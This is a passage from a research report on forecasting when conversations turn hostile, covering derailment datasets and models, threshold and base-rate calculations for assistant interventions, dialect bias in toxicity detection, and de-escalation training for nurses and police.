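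### Wikipedia editors and Reddit debaters

Most of this research uses two datasets. The older one comes from *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) and covers Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. The researchers started with roughly 50 million conversations. Only about 1% of comments on these pages are antisocial, so they used a toxicity classifier to find likely candidates. Three crowdworkers then judged whether the last comment in each candidate personally attacked another participant. The researchers kept only the 14% that all three called an attack, and had other workers check that the earlier comments were civil. This produced 1,270 conversations, including civil ones for comparison. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) expanded the set to 4,188.

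The same 2019 paper introduced the second dataset, from Reddit's ChangeMyView. A conversation counts as derailed if a moderator removed one of its comments for breaking the forum's rule against being rude or hostile to other users. The original version had 6,842 conversations, and Tran and colleagues extended it to 19,578.

In both datasets, the researchers paired every derailing conversation with a civil one of similar length from the same talk page or under the same Reddit post. Exactly half of the conversations therefore derail, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The pairing also prevents a model from scoring well just by learning that arguments about politics or religion often turn nasty.

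The pairing is a good way to test whether a model has learned anything about how conversations go wrong, but it is little help in estimating precision where hostility is rare. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil list this as a limitation of their work. A real system would need a higher threshold, and they did not know whether it would still catch enough attacks with one.

The pairing could also make forecasters look worse than they would in ordinary use. The civil conversations in these datasets come from the same pages and posts as the attacks, so many of them are disputes too. Most conversations with an assistant are not disputes, and a forecaster might hardly ever flag a request for a recipe. The false positive rates below may therefore be higher than they would be in an assistant's ordinary conversations, though not necessarily in ones like the debugging example, where the user is already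 annoyed.

The labels also have weaknesses. The Wikipedia set excludes conversations with any rude comment before the final attack, so, as Kim and colleagues point out, it probably contains few conversations that became tense and then recovered. The Reddit set has no such filter, so some of its conversations may contain an insult well before the comment that a moderator removed. A model that triggers after that insult is scored as having forecast hostility when it only detected hostility that was already there. Moderators also miss some hostile comments, so some apparent false alarms may have occurred in conversations that did turn hostile.

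### From politeness cues to CRAFT

The first forecaster, built by Zhang and colleagues, used only the opening comment and the first reply. They found that conversations that opened with a direct question, or with a sentence beginning with "you", were more likely to derail. Conversations that opened with a greeting, thanks or a hedge such as "it seems" were more likely to stay civil. In replies, frequent use of "you" was associated with derailment, and starting sentences with "I" or "we" was associated with staying civil.

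They then gave a simple statistical model the openings of two paired conversations and had it pick the one that would end in an attack. The table shows how often the model chose correctly using different kinds of evidence.

| What the choice was based on | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The editors' experience and anonymity | 51.2% |
| Individual words | 56.7% |
| Toxicity scores | 60.5% |
| Politeness cues and type of opening | 61.6% |
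| Politeness cues, type of opening and toxicity scores | 64.9% |
| Human judgement | 72.0% |

The human figure comes from 100 pairs, with three volunteers voting on each. It shows that people can detect early signs of hostility in a civil opening, but are wrong more than a quarter of the time. The task was also easier than the one an assistant would face, because the volunteers and the model had to pick which of two conversations would derail. An assistant has to judge a single conversation that may or may not derail.

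Politeness cues also helped predict attacks that came later in a conversation. In the 282 pairs where the attack came after the fourth comment, a model using these cues picked the conversation with the attack 67.4% of the time, while a model using individual words did no better than chance.

CRAFT, a neural network that Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil introduced in 2019, was the first of these forecasters to update its estimate as comments arrived. One part converts each comment into a list of numbers. A second combines these lists, in order, into a running summary of the conversation, and a third uses the summary to calculate the probability that the conversation will turn hostile. A few thousand labelled conversations are too few to train such a network from scratch, so the researchers first trained it to generate replies, using a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations for one version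 and over 600,000 from Reddit for the other. Without this stage, CRAFT did no better than guessing.

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil reported that their model, CRAFT, forecast attacks with 66.5% accuracy in Wikipedia conversations and 63.4% in Reddit conversations. Its first warning came about three comments before the attack in the Wikipedia conversations and about four in the Reddit ones. In over half of the Wikipedia conversations where CRAFT correctly forecast an attack, a moderator would have had at least three hours to step in. An assistant usually replies within seconds or minutes, so for early steering, the number of messages left matters more than the number of hours.

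CRAFT's predictions also depended somewhat on the order of comments. When the researchers shuffled the comments before a trigger, about a fifth of Wikipedia triggers and 12% of Reddit triggers disappeared.

Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, got better results by starting from a language model pretrained on a large body of general text. They also tried training on unfinished conversations, which seems closer to how a forecaster would be used. On the cleaner data, this gave earlier warnings but slightly reduced performance. On the noisier data, it made performance much worse. A likely reason is that every fragment carries the label of the whole conversation, so a friendly opening is treated as a warning sign if the participants turned hostile ten messages later.

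### Thirteen models on the same test

By 2025, researchers were using different thresholds and test procedures, which made progress hard to measure. Tran and colleagues ran 13 models through the same procedure, repeating each test five times. The table gives the results for five of the models on the larger Reddit dataset.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Mean horizon (messages) | Forecast recovery (points) |
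|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 | +4.9 |
| BERT-base | 65.3% | 70.1% | 39.5% | 4.4 | +1.9 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.9% | 73.7% | 36.0% | 4.2 | +1.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 76.0% | 34.6% | 4.0 | +2.9 |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 | +1.8 |

For every 100 conversations that derailed and 100 that stayed civil, Gemma2 correctly flagged 76 of the first group and wrongly flagged 34 of the second, an accuracy of 71.0%. It did slightly worse on Wikipedia conversations, with an accuracy of 69.2% and a false positive rate of 36.9%.

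Models have improved since CRAFT, mostly by raising fewer false alarms. CRAFT caught more attacks than Gemma2 and warned of them earlier because it flagged conversations so readily, including more than half of the civil ones.

Today's leading models are much stronger than any of these 13, the largest of which has 14 billion parameters. A stronger model might well forecast better, but there is presumably a limit to how well any model can do, because whether an argument ends in an insult depends partly on things that have not happened yet, such as whether a participant apologises or stops replying.

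Tran and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on the earlier conversation. When Gemma2 saw only the latest message, its accuracy fell from 71.0% to 68.7%. DeBERTaV3-large's accuracy fell by one point. So much of what these models do is spot messages that sound tense on their own. That might be enough for finding heated arguments, but it would serve an assistant poorly, because the best response depends on what came before. A user might write "Third time. Just answer the question." because the assistant's last three answers were wrong or because the user misread them.

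The threshold mattered more than usual. Across five runs of each of the six best models, the threshold that gave the highest accuracy averaged 0.65, and 28 of the 30 were above 0.5. Without a tuned threshold, Gemma2's accuracy dropped to 67.4%. The researchers suspect this happens because forecasters are trained only on the moment before the final comment. A model trained this way is shown a tense conversation after the participants have made peace, but never learns that conversations can recover from the tense moment in the middle, so it overestimates the danger of such moments in testing. A forecast of 0.6 from one of these models therefore should not be read as a 60% chance of an attack.

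### Taking a forecast back

Under the usual scoring, a model's first warning that a conversation will turn hostile counts as its final prediction, even if it later predicts otherwise. Tran and colleagues therefore added a measure called forecast recovery, which gives a model credit for withdrawing a mistaken warning.

Suppose a forecaster with a threshold of 0.65 follows the debugging conversation. The forecast is 0.40 after the user reports that the second fix failed. It rises to 0.72 at "Third time. Just answer the question.", so the system triggers. The fourth fix produces a different error, the user writes "OK, that's progress", and the forecast drops to 0.35. If the conversation ends there without an insult, the drop is a correct recovery. If the user's next message is an insult, it is an incorrect recovery, because the forecaster had the right answer and gave it up. (The numbers are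 invented.)

The measure subtracts the incorrect recoveries from the correct ones:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{CR}{N} - \frac{IR}{N}$$

Here CR and IR are the numbers of correct and incorrect recoveries, and N is the number of conversations in the test. Gemma2 made correct recoveries in 8.4% of conversations and incorrect ones in 6.6%, for a score of +1.8 points. When it saw only the latest message, its score fell to −4.7, a much clearer change than in its accuracy. Context seems to help a model mainly to recognise when a tense moment has passed.

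In the same figures, 69% of all the conversations in which Gemma2 triggered went on to derail. Among those where its forecast later dropped back below the threshold, 44% still derailed (6.6 out of 15.0). A drop therefore suggests less risk, but not so little that the danger can be treated as over, at least where half of all conversations end in an attack. Even when the lower forecast is correct, it comes too late if the assistant has already withdrawn from the task.

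### Newer approaches

Training a forecaster takes labelled data, which most developers of assistants don't have. In *Can LLMs Be Efficient Predictors of Conversational Derailment?*, Olpadkar, Bajaj and Barrett (2025) tested general-purpose language models without this training. They asked the models after each message whether the conversation would derail, and gave some of them example conversations in the prompt. GPT-4o was 68.3% accurate on Wikipedia conversations with 200 examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 64.7% accurate on the original Reddit dataset with 10.

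Both results came with a lot of false alarms. GPT-4o caught 86.4% of the attacks on Wikipedia and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 89.3% of those on Reddit. Since half of the conversations derail, the false positive rate follows from the other two figures:

$$\text{false positive rate} = 1 + \text{recall} - 2 \times \text{accuracy}$$

This gives about 50% for GPT-4o and 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After training on the same Reddit dataset, Gemma2 had a false positive rate of 33.1% and an accuracy of 71.9%. The prompted models also answered only true or false, so a developer could not make them more cautious by raising a threshold.

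Olpadkar and colleagues read through the models' mistakes and found two common kinds. The models missed conversations that began politely and gradually turned hostile, and they often flagged debates that were passionate but civil. The second mistake would be a particular problem for an assistant, because a frustrated user with a legitimate complaint can sound much like a passionate debater. All of these models date from 2024, so current ones may be better at telling intensity from hostility.

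In *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) had a fine-tuned language model write several possible continuations of a conversation and based the prediction on what most of them had in common. If eight out of ten continuations ended in an attack, for instance, the system would predict an attack. Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on the English benchmarks. The method suits an assistant quite well, because the assistant could in principle predict how a user would react to each of several draft replies. However, the system made its prediction immediately before the final comment, which Kim and colleagues call unrealistic because nobody in a live conversation knows which comment will be the last.

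The highest score comes from *Toxicity Ahead*, the December 2025 study of GitHub discussions. In its method, a language model first summarises how the participants are treating each other, leaving out all technical details, and then estimates the probability of derailment from the summary alone. With Qwen 2.5, the method reached an F1 score of 0.901, with a precision of 94.5% and a recall of 86.2%.

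A live system would probably do worse, for several reasons. The researchers cut each toxic thread just before its first toxic comment, so the forecaster had to make only one decision, at the point when tension was probably highest. They also left out 34 threads in which toxicity appeared without warning. That makes sense for studying warning signs, but a live forecaster would encounter such threads too. If it had missed all 34, its recall would have fallen from 86% to about 71%. The F1 score also depends heavily on the threshold. It was 0.901 at 0.3, the best of the four thresholds they tried, and 0.644 at 0.5. On another research group's GitHub threads, the method's best score was 0.797.

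Still, the method clearly improved on CRAFT, which scored no higher than 0.580 on the original threads. A summary of how people are treating each other may be a better basis for a forecast than the raw text, which on GitHub is full of code and error messages.

A related approach trains a forecaster to recognise what people are doing with their words, such as criticising, thanking or disagreeing. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (Yuan, De Kock and Leckie, 2026) used a language model to label sentences with these speech acts. The labels follow the intended meaning, so a sarcastic "yeah, you're right" counts as disagreement. The forecaster learned to identify speech acts and predict derailment at the same time, and it didn't need the labels after training.

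Yuan and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia, Reddit and GitHub with training sets of different sizes. They scored the models on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for derailing and civil conversations, and combined the results across training sizes. Their best model scored 62.5 on Wikipedia, 65.3 on Reddit and 71.6 on GitHub, less than one point ahead of an ordinary text model each time. Its advantage was larger when they measured how well the models ranked risky conversations above safe ones, particularly on GitHub, where it scored 66.8 and the ordinary model 57.2. With nearly 12,000 training conversations from Reddit, the advantage disappeared. Speech acts therefore seem most useful to a developer who has only a few hundred labelled conversations, as anyone building a forecaster for a new assistant likely would.

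These forecasters differ in how much they depend on knowing where a conversation ends.

| Study | When the forecast is made | Depends on knowing the ending? |
|---|---|---|
| *Conversations Gone Awry* | Once, after the first reply | No |
| Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (CRAFT) | After every message | No |
| Tran and colleagues | After every message | No |
| Olpadkar and colleagues | After every message except the first | No |
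| Zhang, McKeown and Muresan | Once, just before the final comment | Yes |
| *Toxicity Ahead* | Once, just before the first toxic comment | Yes |
| Yuan and colleagues | After every message, then averaged | Only for the average |

Yuan and colleagues average the forecasts over the whole conversation so that one brief spike is not enough to flag it as turning hostile. That average is complete only when the conversation ends, so a live system would need a running average.

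Knowing where a conversation ends may improve a model's accuracy less than it appears to. Forecast recovery is the accuracy a model would have had if only its last forecast counted, minus its actual accuracy. For Gemma2, the difference is 1.8 points, so its last forecasts alone would have been right 72.8% of the time. A threshold chosen for that single decision might raise this figure slightly. If the same is true on GitHub, most of the gap between *Toxicity Ahead* and the other studies comes from something else, such as the choice of threads or the summaries.

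### What changes when one party is an assistant

None of these studies tested a forecaster on people talking with an assistant. Yuan and colleagues provide the closest evidence on whether one would work in that setting, because they trained models on one site and tested them on another.

Models trained on one site sometimes worked well on another. The best model trained on Reddit scored 61.5 on Wikipedia, almost as high as the 62.5 for training on Wikipedia itself. But none of the models trained on GitHub scored above 36.2 on Reddit, although random guessing gets 50. A model that gave the same answer for every Reddit conversation would score about 33, so these models were probably doing something close to that. They could still rank the conversations slightly better than chance, but the threshold that had worked on GitHub was wrong for Reddit. A developer who reused a forecaster and its threshold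 from any of these sites could have the same problem.

Moving from arguments between people to conversations with an assistant is also a bigger change than moving from one website to another, partly because the assistant is one of the two parties. In arguments between people, some warning signs come from the person who is eventually attacked. *Conversations Gone Awry* found that when the future attacker wrote the opening comment, the person replying often pushed back, using "you" a lot, and may have made things worse. Assistants rarely do this. They also habitually hedge and thank people, so their politeness is weak evidence of where a conversation is heading. A forecaster would have to rely mostly on the user's messages, and some cues there would mean something different. For example, direct questions were a warning sign between Wikipedia editors, but they are the normal way to ask an assistant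 for help.

Being a participant also has an advantage, because the assistant writes every second message. If it had an average of 3.9 messages' warning, as Gemma2 did, it would have about two replies in which to change its approach.

Another difference is that the user may be angry at a fault rather than an opponent. The nearest parallel is GitHub. In *Toxicity Ahead*, the most common trigger was a failed tool or piece of code, which accounted for 23% of the toxic threads. Of the comments in which discussions began to sour, 43% expressed bitter frustration and 23% impatience, but only 6% were insulting. These comments sound very much like the debugging user's. However, the study started from threads that had turned toxic, so its figures do not show how many frustrated people got their bug fixed and left satisfied.

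When a technical fault is causing the frustration, the best evidence of whether the conversation will turn hostile may be whether the next fix works, rather than the user's tone. A moderator's forecasting model can't test the fix, but a coding assistant often can by running the code. The summaries in *Toxicity Ahead* deliberately leave out technical details. This makes sense for spotting quarrels between programmers, but it would remove the most useful information an assistant has.

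Finally, conversations with an assistant are private, while people on Wikipedia and ChangeMyView argue in public, where moderators can remove what they write. A user alone with an assistant has less to lose by being rude but also no reputation to defend, so hostility could be more or less common than in public and could follow different warning signs. Without moderators, a developer also lacks labels. On Reddit, researchers can count each removed comment as a derailment without labeling it themselves. For private conversations, someone would have to read the logs and decide which messages were attacks on the assistant. The two automatic detectors that Zeng and colleagues ran on chatbot conversations hardly agreed on which messages to flag. Without reliable labels for its own users' conversations, a developer can't set a sensible threshold or find out how often the forecaster is wrong.

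## How sure should an assistant be before it acts?

A developer without labeled data from its own users can still roughly estimate how useful a forecast is by guessing how common hostility is and how much good or harm each action does. Even loose estimates are enough to distinguish actions that need almost no confidence from those that need more than any forecaster tested so far could provide.

### What a trigger means when hostility is rare

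On the larger Reddit dataset, Gemma2 triggers in 76.1% of the conversations that derail and in 34.2% of those that stay civil. Suppose it had the same error rates in 1,000 conversations with an assistant, 10 of which would turn hostile. It would trigger correctly in about 8 conversations and wrongly in about 339. Its precision would be

$$\frac{0.761 \times 0.01}{0.761 \times 0.01 + 0.342 \times 0.99} \approx 2.2\%$$

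or about 45 false alarms for every correct trigger. If 1 conversation in 10 would turn hostile, precision would rise to about 20%, with four false alarms for every correct trigger.

The reason is easier to see in odds. A trigger is about 2.2 times (0.761/0.342) as likely in a conversation that will derail as in one that won't, so it multiplies the odds of derailment by about 2.2, whatever they were before. At a base rate of 1%, the odds go from 1:99 to about 2.2:99, so the risk roughly doubles but is still only about 2%.

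The forecaster's own scores need the same correction. In a sample of 84 Reddit conversations, Kim and colleagues found that Gemma2's estimate averaged 0.72 at the moments when it triggered. The model learned from data in which half of the conversations derail, where the odds start at 1. A score of 0.72 means that the conversation so far has raised those odds to 0.72/0.28, or about 2.6. At a base rate of 1%, the odds become

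$$\frac{0.72}{0.28} \times \frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.026$$

which is a probability of about 2.5%. At a base rate of 10%, the same score means about 22%. For the real probability to reach 50% at a base rate of 1%, the score would have to be 0.99.

These figures assume that the error rates carry over from Reddit to conversations with an assistant, and they may not. Yuan and colleagues trained five models on Wikipedia disputes and tested them on Reddit. Although both sites host arguments between people, none of the models scored above 51.2 on macro-F1, where random guessing gets 50. The error rates could also be lower than on Reddit, since few requests to an assistant are disputes. But with the same recall and a base rate of 1%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 34.2% to below 0.8% for half of the triggers to be correct.

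Hostile messages are rare, which makes accurate flagging hard even for systems that only have to recognise messages already written. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that precision stayed low even when models flagged only their highest-scoring tweets. Lowering the cutoff to catch more hate produced many false positives. The models' rankings were still useful for deciding which tweets human moderators should read first.

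A developer can raise the base rate by running the forecaster only where trouble is more likely, such as after two failed fixes. Perhaps 1 in 10 of those conversations would turn hostile, though nobody has measured this. Predicting which ones would be harder, because nearly all of the users would sound annoyed. The developer would also have to avoid counting the failed fixes twice. They are already reflected in the 10% starting estimate, so a forecaster that reacts mainly to signs of failure would add little.

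### Where acting starts to pay

Whether a 2% or 20% chance of hostility is enough depends on the action. Let p be the probability that the conversation will turn hostile if the assistant carries on as before. Let C be the cost of steering a conversation that would have stayed civil, H the harm done by hostility, and s the chance that steering averts it. Steering brings an expected benefit of psH and an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so it pays when

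$$psH > (1-p)C$$

Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{C}{C + sH}$$

The table applies this to the actions from the beginning of the report. H is 100 throughout, and the values of C and s are invented, since nobody has measured them for an assistant.

| Action | Cost if needless (C) | Chance of averting hostility (s) | Acting pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent adjustment: a more careful fix | 0.1 | 30% | 0.3% |
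| Silent adjustment: a shorter, blander answer | 1 | 5% | 17% |
| Open check-in | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Change of subject or approach | 3 | 20% | 13% |
| Soft withdrawal | 30 | 30% | 50% |
| Hard disengagement | 60 | 30% | 67% |
| Passing the conversation to another model | 0.5 | 20% | 2.4% |
| Passing the conversation to a person | 10 | 40% | 20% |

With these numbers, a Gemma2 trigger at a base rate of 1% would justify only the more careful fix. At a base rate of 10%, it would also justify a check-in or a change of approach, but it would still be far from enough to justify withdrawal.

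The careful fix has such a low threshold because civil users want working code too. Checking it takes some computing and perhaps a few seconds. If the benefit to an ordinary user outweighs that, C is negative and the assistant should check the fix however low the forecast is. In the debugging example, three failed fixes are reason enough to test the fourth before sending it, even without a forecast of hostility.

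Some silent adjustments have greater downsides, though. A shorter answer may leave out the line the user needed, and shortening it doesn't help fix the bug.

The case against withdrawing on a weak forecast doesn't depend much on the invented numbers. If losing the assistant's help is at least as bad for a civil user as a hostile ending would be, then C is at least as large as H and, since s cannot exceed 1, the threshold is at least 50%. At a base rate of 1%, the forecaster would need a score of 0.99 or more to reach that threshold. It's also doubtful that s is high for withdrawal, because a user who has lost the assistant's help may well type the insult anyway. Hard disengagement is even worse for a civil user than soft withdrawal, because the user can't reverse it, and there is no obvious reason it would avert more hostility.

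One could object that being insulted is much worse than being left with broken code, which is plausible when the target is a person in a group chat. When the target is the assistant, the harm includes the user's wasted time and, depending on how much weight one gives the possibility that the model has interests, harm to the model. The threshold for a check-in rises from 5% to 33% if H is 10 instead of 100, and falls to 0.5% if H is 1,000. People who disagree about early steering may therefore make the same forecast but assign different values to H.

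The formula leaves out two things that count against intrusive actions. First, steering may itself provoke hostility. If a check-in angered 1 in 50 users who would otherwise have stayed civil, that would add 2 to its C and raise its threshold from 5% to 13%. Second, C can also apply in conversations that would have turned hostile. If it applies every time the assistant acts, the threshold becomes C/(sH). This makes almost no difference to the check-in, but it raises the threshold for soft withdrawal in the table to 100%, so soft withdrawal would never be worthwhile.

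### Waiting for one more message

An assistant can also delay the decision until it knows more. Kim and colleagues studied how people do this by turning forecasting into a game. Nine university student volunteers read Reddit arguments one comment at a time. After each comment, a player either revealed the next one or guessed that the conversation would end in an attack. After a warm-up, each player played two rounds of ten conversations, half of which derailed, and learned after each conversation whether they had been right. The game used 84 different conversations.

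By the second round, the players were about as accurate as Gemma2 but made different mistakes. They raised false alarms in 15.6% of civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for Gemma2 on the same sample, but caught only 55.6% of the attacks. The experiment was small. Nine players judged five civil conversations each, so 15.6% is 7 false alarms in 45 judgements, and one more or fewer would change the rate by over two points. The players' false alarm rate fell from 24.4% in the first round, which suggests that they learned to hold back with practice.

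Gemma2's estimate of the risk averaged 0.61 when the players triggered and 0.72 when the model itself did, so the players were not simply waiting for stronger signs of trouble. They seem to have been better at telling which tense moments would pass, since the estimated risk fell immediately after only 24% of their triggers, compared with 61% of the model's.

Kim and colleagues built a rule to imitate this:

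1. When the estimated risk exceeds the usual threshold, a second language model writes ten possible next replies.
2. The forecaster estimates the risk again after each of the ten.
3. If at least eight of the replies bring the risk back below the threshold, the system waits for the real next comment. Otherwise it triggers.

In one conversation about Leonardo DiCaprio's dating life, a participant asked, "So what is your opinion?", then made a pointed guess at the answer. Gemma2 would have raised an alert, but the system waited because nine of the ten simulated replies were calm. The participant turned out to be sincerely trying to understand the other person, and the conversation stayed civil. In another conversation, nine simulated replies were calm, but the real one was sarcastic. The system never raised an alert, and a moderator later removed a hostile comment.

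Across the full Reddit test set, the rule cut the false positive rate from 34.3% to 26.7%. Accuracy stayed at 70.9% because recall also fell, from 76.1% to 68.4%. The table shows the results these rates would give at the two base rates used above. The figures for people come from the much smaller sample in the game.

| Who decides | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 1 in 10 turn hostile | Precision if 1 in 100 do |
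|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 76.1% | 34.3% | 20% | 2.2% |
| Gemma2 with the waiting rule | 68.4% | 26.7% | 22% | 2.5% |
| People, second round | 55.6% | 15.6% | 28% | 3.5% |

If 1% of conversations turn hostile, a system with the players' error rates would still raise about 28 false alarms for every correct one. Better judgement about when to wait helps, but not nearly enough to justify withdrawing from a conversation.

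It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the simulations, since a developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. When Kim and colleagues did this, using the test data to help choose the threshold, they matched the waiting rule's false positive rate of 26.7% with a recall of 66.8%. The waiting rule's recall was only 1.6 points higher, and it varied by several points between training runs. On Wikipedia conversations, the rule barely reduced false alarms (from 36.7% to 35.3%), and a higher threshold did better. Kim and colleagues expected little improvement there because the Wikipedia set contains few recoveries to anticipate.

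The simulations look only one reply ahead, and Kim and colleagues note that they may reflect the biases of the model that writes them. The rule can delay a trigger but cannot make one happen earlier when the simulated replies turn hostile. The researchers tested the rule only on English discussions in two online communities, and they call for careful user studies before anyone deploys it.

An assistant would have to adapt the rule, because it can't stay silent for a turn while other people talk. Waiting would mean sending the reply it would have sent anyway. It could simulate how the user might react to that reply, but this is a different task from the one Kim and colleagues tested. In the debugging example, the simplest course is to send a carefully checked fourth fix and see whether it works. The user's next message will be better evidence than ten simulated ones, and the assistant can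 still ask what went wrong if the fix fails.

### Who gets the false alarms

The calculations so far assume that false alarms are spread evenly across users. In that case, most users would occasionally get a check-in they didn't need, the kind of error people already complain about in derailment warnings. But if a system reacts to the way someone normally writes, that person will get false alarms repeatedly.

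The best evidence of this concerns African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of messages with the same content, one in AAVE and one in standard American English. All 19 were more likely to judge the AAVE version angry, by 15 percentage points on average, and 18 were more likely to judge it toxic, by 9 points on average. The models came from nine organisations and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Törnberg constructed the messages and used only 20 pairs for these two judgements, so the size of the gap could be quite different in ordinary writing.

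*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) instead used real messages, 875 tweets from Los Angeles labeled by people. Only African American annotators fluent in AAVE judged the tweets with many features of the dialect. SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with few AAVE features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made fewer such mistakes overall, but its false positive rate was 2.8 times as high for the AAVE tweets. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and only three annotators were AAVE speakers. Still, the two studies found errors in the same direction using very different methods.

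This problem predates today's language models. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label AAVE tweets offensive as other tweets. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the data. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

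These studies tested models that detect anger or toxicity, not models that forecast derailment. But forecasters are trained on similar text and rely on similar signs, and Tran and colleagues warn that their forecaster may reflect biases in its training data. An assistant using a forecaster with SpanEmo's error rates would wrongly steer 250 of every 1,000 civil conversations in general American English and 600 of every 1,000 in AAVE. A trigger would also be weaker evidence of future hostility for AAVE speakers, so the assistant would have less reason to act on it for the users it flagged most.

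Addressing someone as "you" may also cause false alarms. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, examined news comments that human raters considered harmless. Claude Haiku 5.5 called 12% of them toxic when they contained no "you" or similar word, and 51% when they contained four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. The model flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Yue and Vance found the same tendency on Reddit and Wikipedia but not in conversations with chatbots, so it may matter less for an assistant. A forecaster trained on online arguments could still show this tendency in chatbot conversations, since "you" is one of the real warning signs in those arguments.

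According to *NeuroBridge* (2025), many autistic people prefer a direct style, and some have reported harsh reactions on public forums from people who thought they were being rude when they meant to be factual. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) also describes autistic behaviour that others often see as deliberately offensive. Both papers describe misreadings by people, so they don't show that forecasters make the same mistake. It would be surprising if forecasters didn't, though, because they learned from labels that people supplied.

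For people writing in a second language, the evidence is more indirect still. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues on seven tools for detecting AI-written text. The tools wrongly flagged 61% of essays that people had written for an English-language test, but almost none of those by American eighth-graders. The essays that every tool flagged had more predictable wording. Detecting AI text differs from forecasting hostility, but a limited vocabulary could plausibly cause mistakes in forecasting too. A learner who doesn't know the usual ways to soften a request may write "Just answer the question" without any irritation. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) warns that when developers tune a system on clean English, false flags and extra review could fall more heavily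 on people who mix languages in one message.

Some apparent gaps in false alarms come from how the test set was built. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four language models the same sentences about seven groups, changing only the name of the group. Most of the gaps disappeared, because they had come from reclaimed slurs that the test set included for only some of the groups. This doesn't undermine the findings on dialect, since Törnberg varied how the writer expressed the same thing rather than whom the sentence was about.

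### What a missed attack costs

Triggering less often reduces false alarms, but the system then misses more attacks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the base rate and the action. In Kim and colleagues' test, where half of the conversations derail, the waiting rule avoided about one false alarm for each extra attack it missed. If only 1% of conversations derailed, the same change in error rates would avoid about 98 false alarms for each extra missed attack. That is clearly worthwhile if the action is withdrawal. It may not be if the action is a more careful fix, which has so little downside that even 98 needless fixes could be acceptable for the chance to prevent one attack.

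The harm from failing to predict hostility also depends on who is attacked. If a user unexpectedly insults the assistant, it can still respond, fix the bug or set a boundary. In a group chat, a person may be abused in front of others, and the assistant can't undo that.

Missed attacks are also unevenly distributed across groups. In Wang and Song's test, two of the four models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. All four models had an overall accuracy above 95%, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the gap. In explaining these mistakes, the models often classed the statement about women as personal dislike, although they classed the same words about another group as hate.

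Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-flagging and missed abuse both happen because systems judge a message by its form instead of by what it does. If so, making a system less sensitive to a dialect would reduce false alarms for its speakers but also leave them less protected. Checking only false positives can hide this loss of protection. A system that understands little of a language may rarely flag anything in it, so its speakers appear to be treated fairly even though the system misses most of the abuse against them.

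This conflict is sharpest when the assistant joins a conversation between people, because the speakers affected by false alarms may also be the targets of the attacks it misses. The conflict is much weaker when a user is alone with the assistant, because a less sensitive forecaster then leaves no one else exposed to attack. A developer can therefore set a much higher threshold for intrusive actions in private conversations than in group chats.

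## What do people trained in de-escalation do early, and does it work?

Once or twice a day, nurses on some psychiatric wards score how likely each patient is to become violent, then decide whether to step in. An assistant with a forecaster would do the same automatically. Violence generally fell on wards that adopted this routine, but it also fell on some wards where staff only learned better ways to calm people down. These findings come from nurses and police officers dealing with people face to face, so they only partly apply to an assistant.

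### What staff learn to do

De-escalation means calming someone down with words, tone and body language instead of force. *Effectiveness of De-Escalation in Reducing Aggression and Coercion in Acute Psychiatric Units* (Celofiga, Kores Plesnicar and colleagues, 2022) describes a 16-hour course for staff in Slovenia's psychiatric hospitals. Staff practise managing their own emotional reactions. One staff member talks to the patient, using short sentences and avoiding complicated questions. They listen, paraphrase what the patient has said, work out what the patient wants, look for something to agree on and offer choices. The course also covers apologising, taking responsibility, setting limits, changing the subject and withdrawing.

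Staff also learn to avoid false promises, jargon, making light of the problem, "why" questions, claims to know what the patient is thinking, and stock phrases such as "calm down". An assistant could easily make several of these mistakes. Saying "You seem frustrated" is guessing at the user's state of mind. After three failed fixes, the assistant should not promise "This will fix it" unless it has tested the code.

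*De‐Escalation in United Kingdom Inpatient Mental Health Care* (Ugwuocha, Neilson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 main studies, nine of which identified communication or the staff-patient relationship as a key influence on whether de-escalation worked. Emotionally reactive replies were associated with more escalation. Incidents also clustered at predictable times such as mealtimes, medication rounds and staff handovers, which staff can prepare for without predicting which patient will get angry.

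Police officers learn some of the same skills. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention programmes, describes a course called Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT). It prepares officers to deal with people who are behaving erratically and don't have a gun. Officers practise listening to understand rather than just to respond. They also learn to take a "tactical pause" when safe, and to use time and distance so that they don't have to react instantly. The course still allows force where appropriate.

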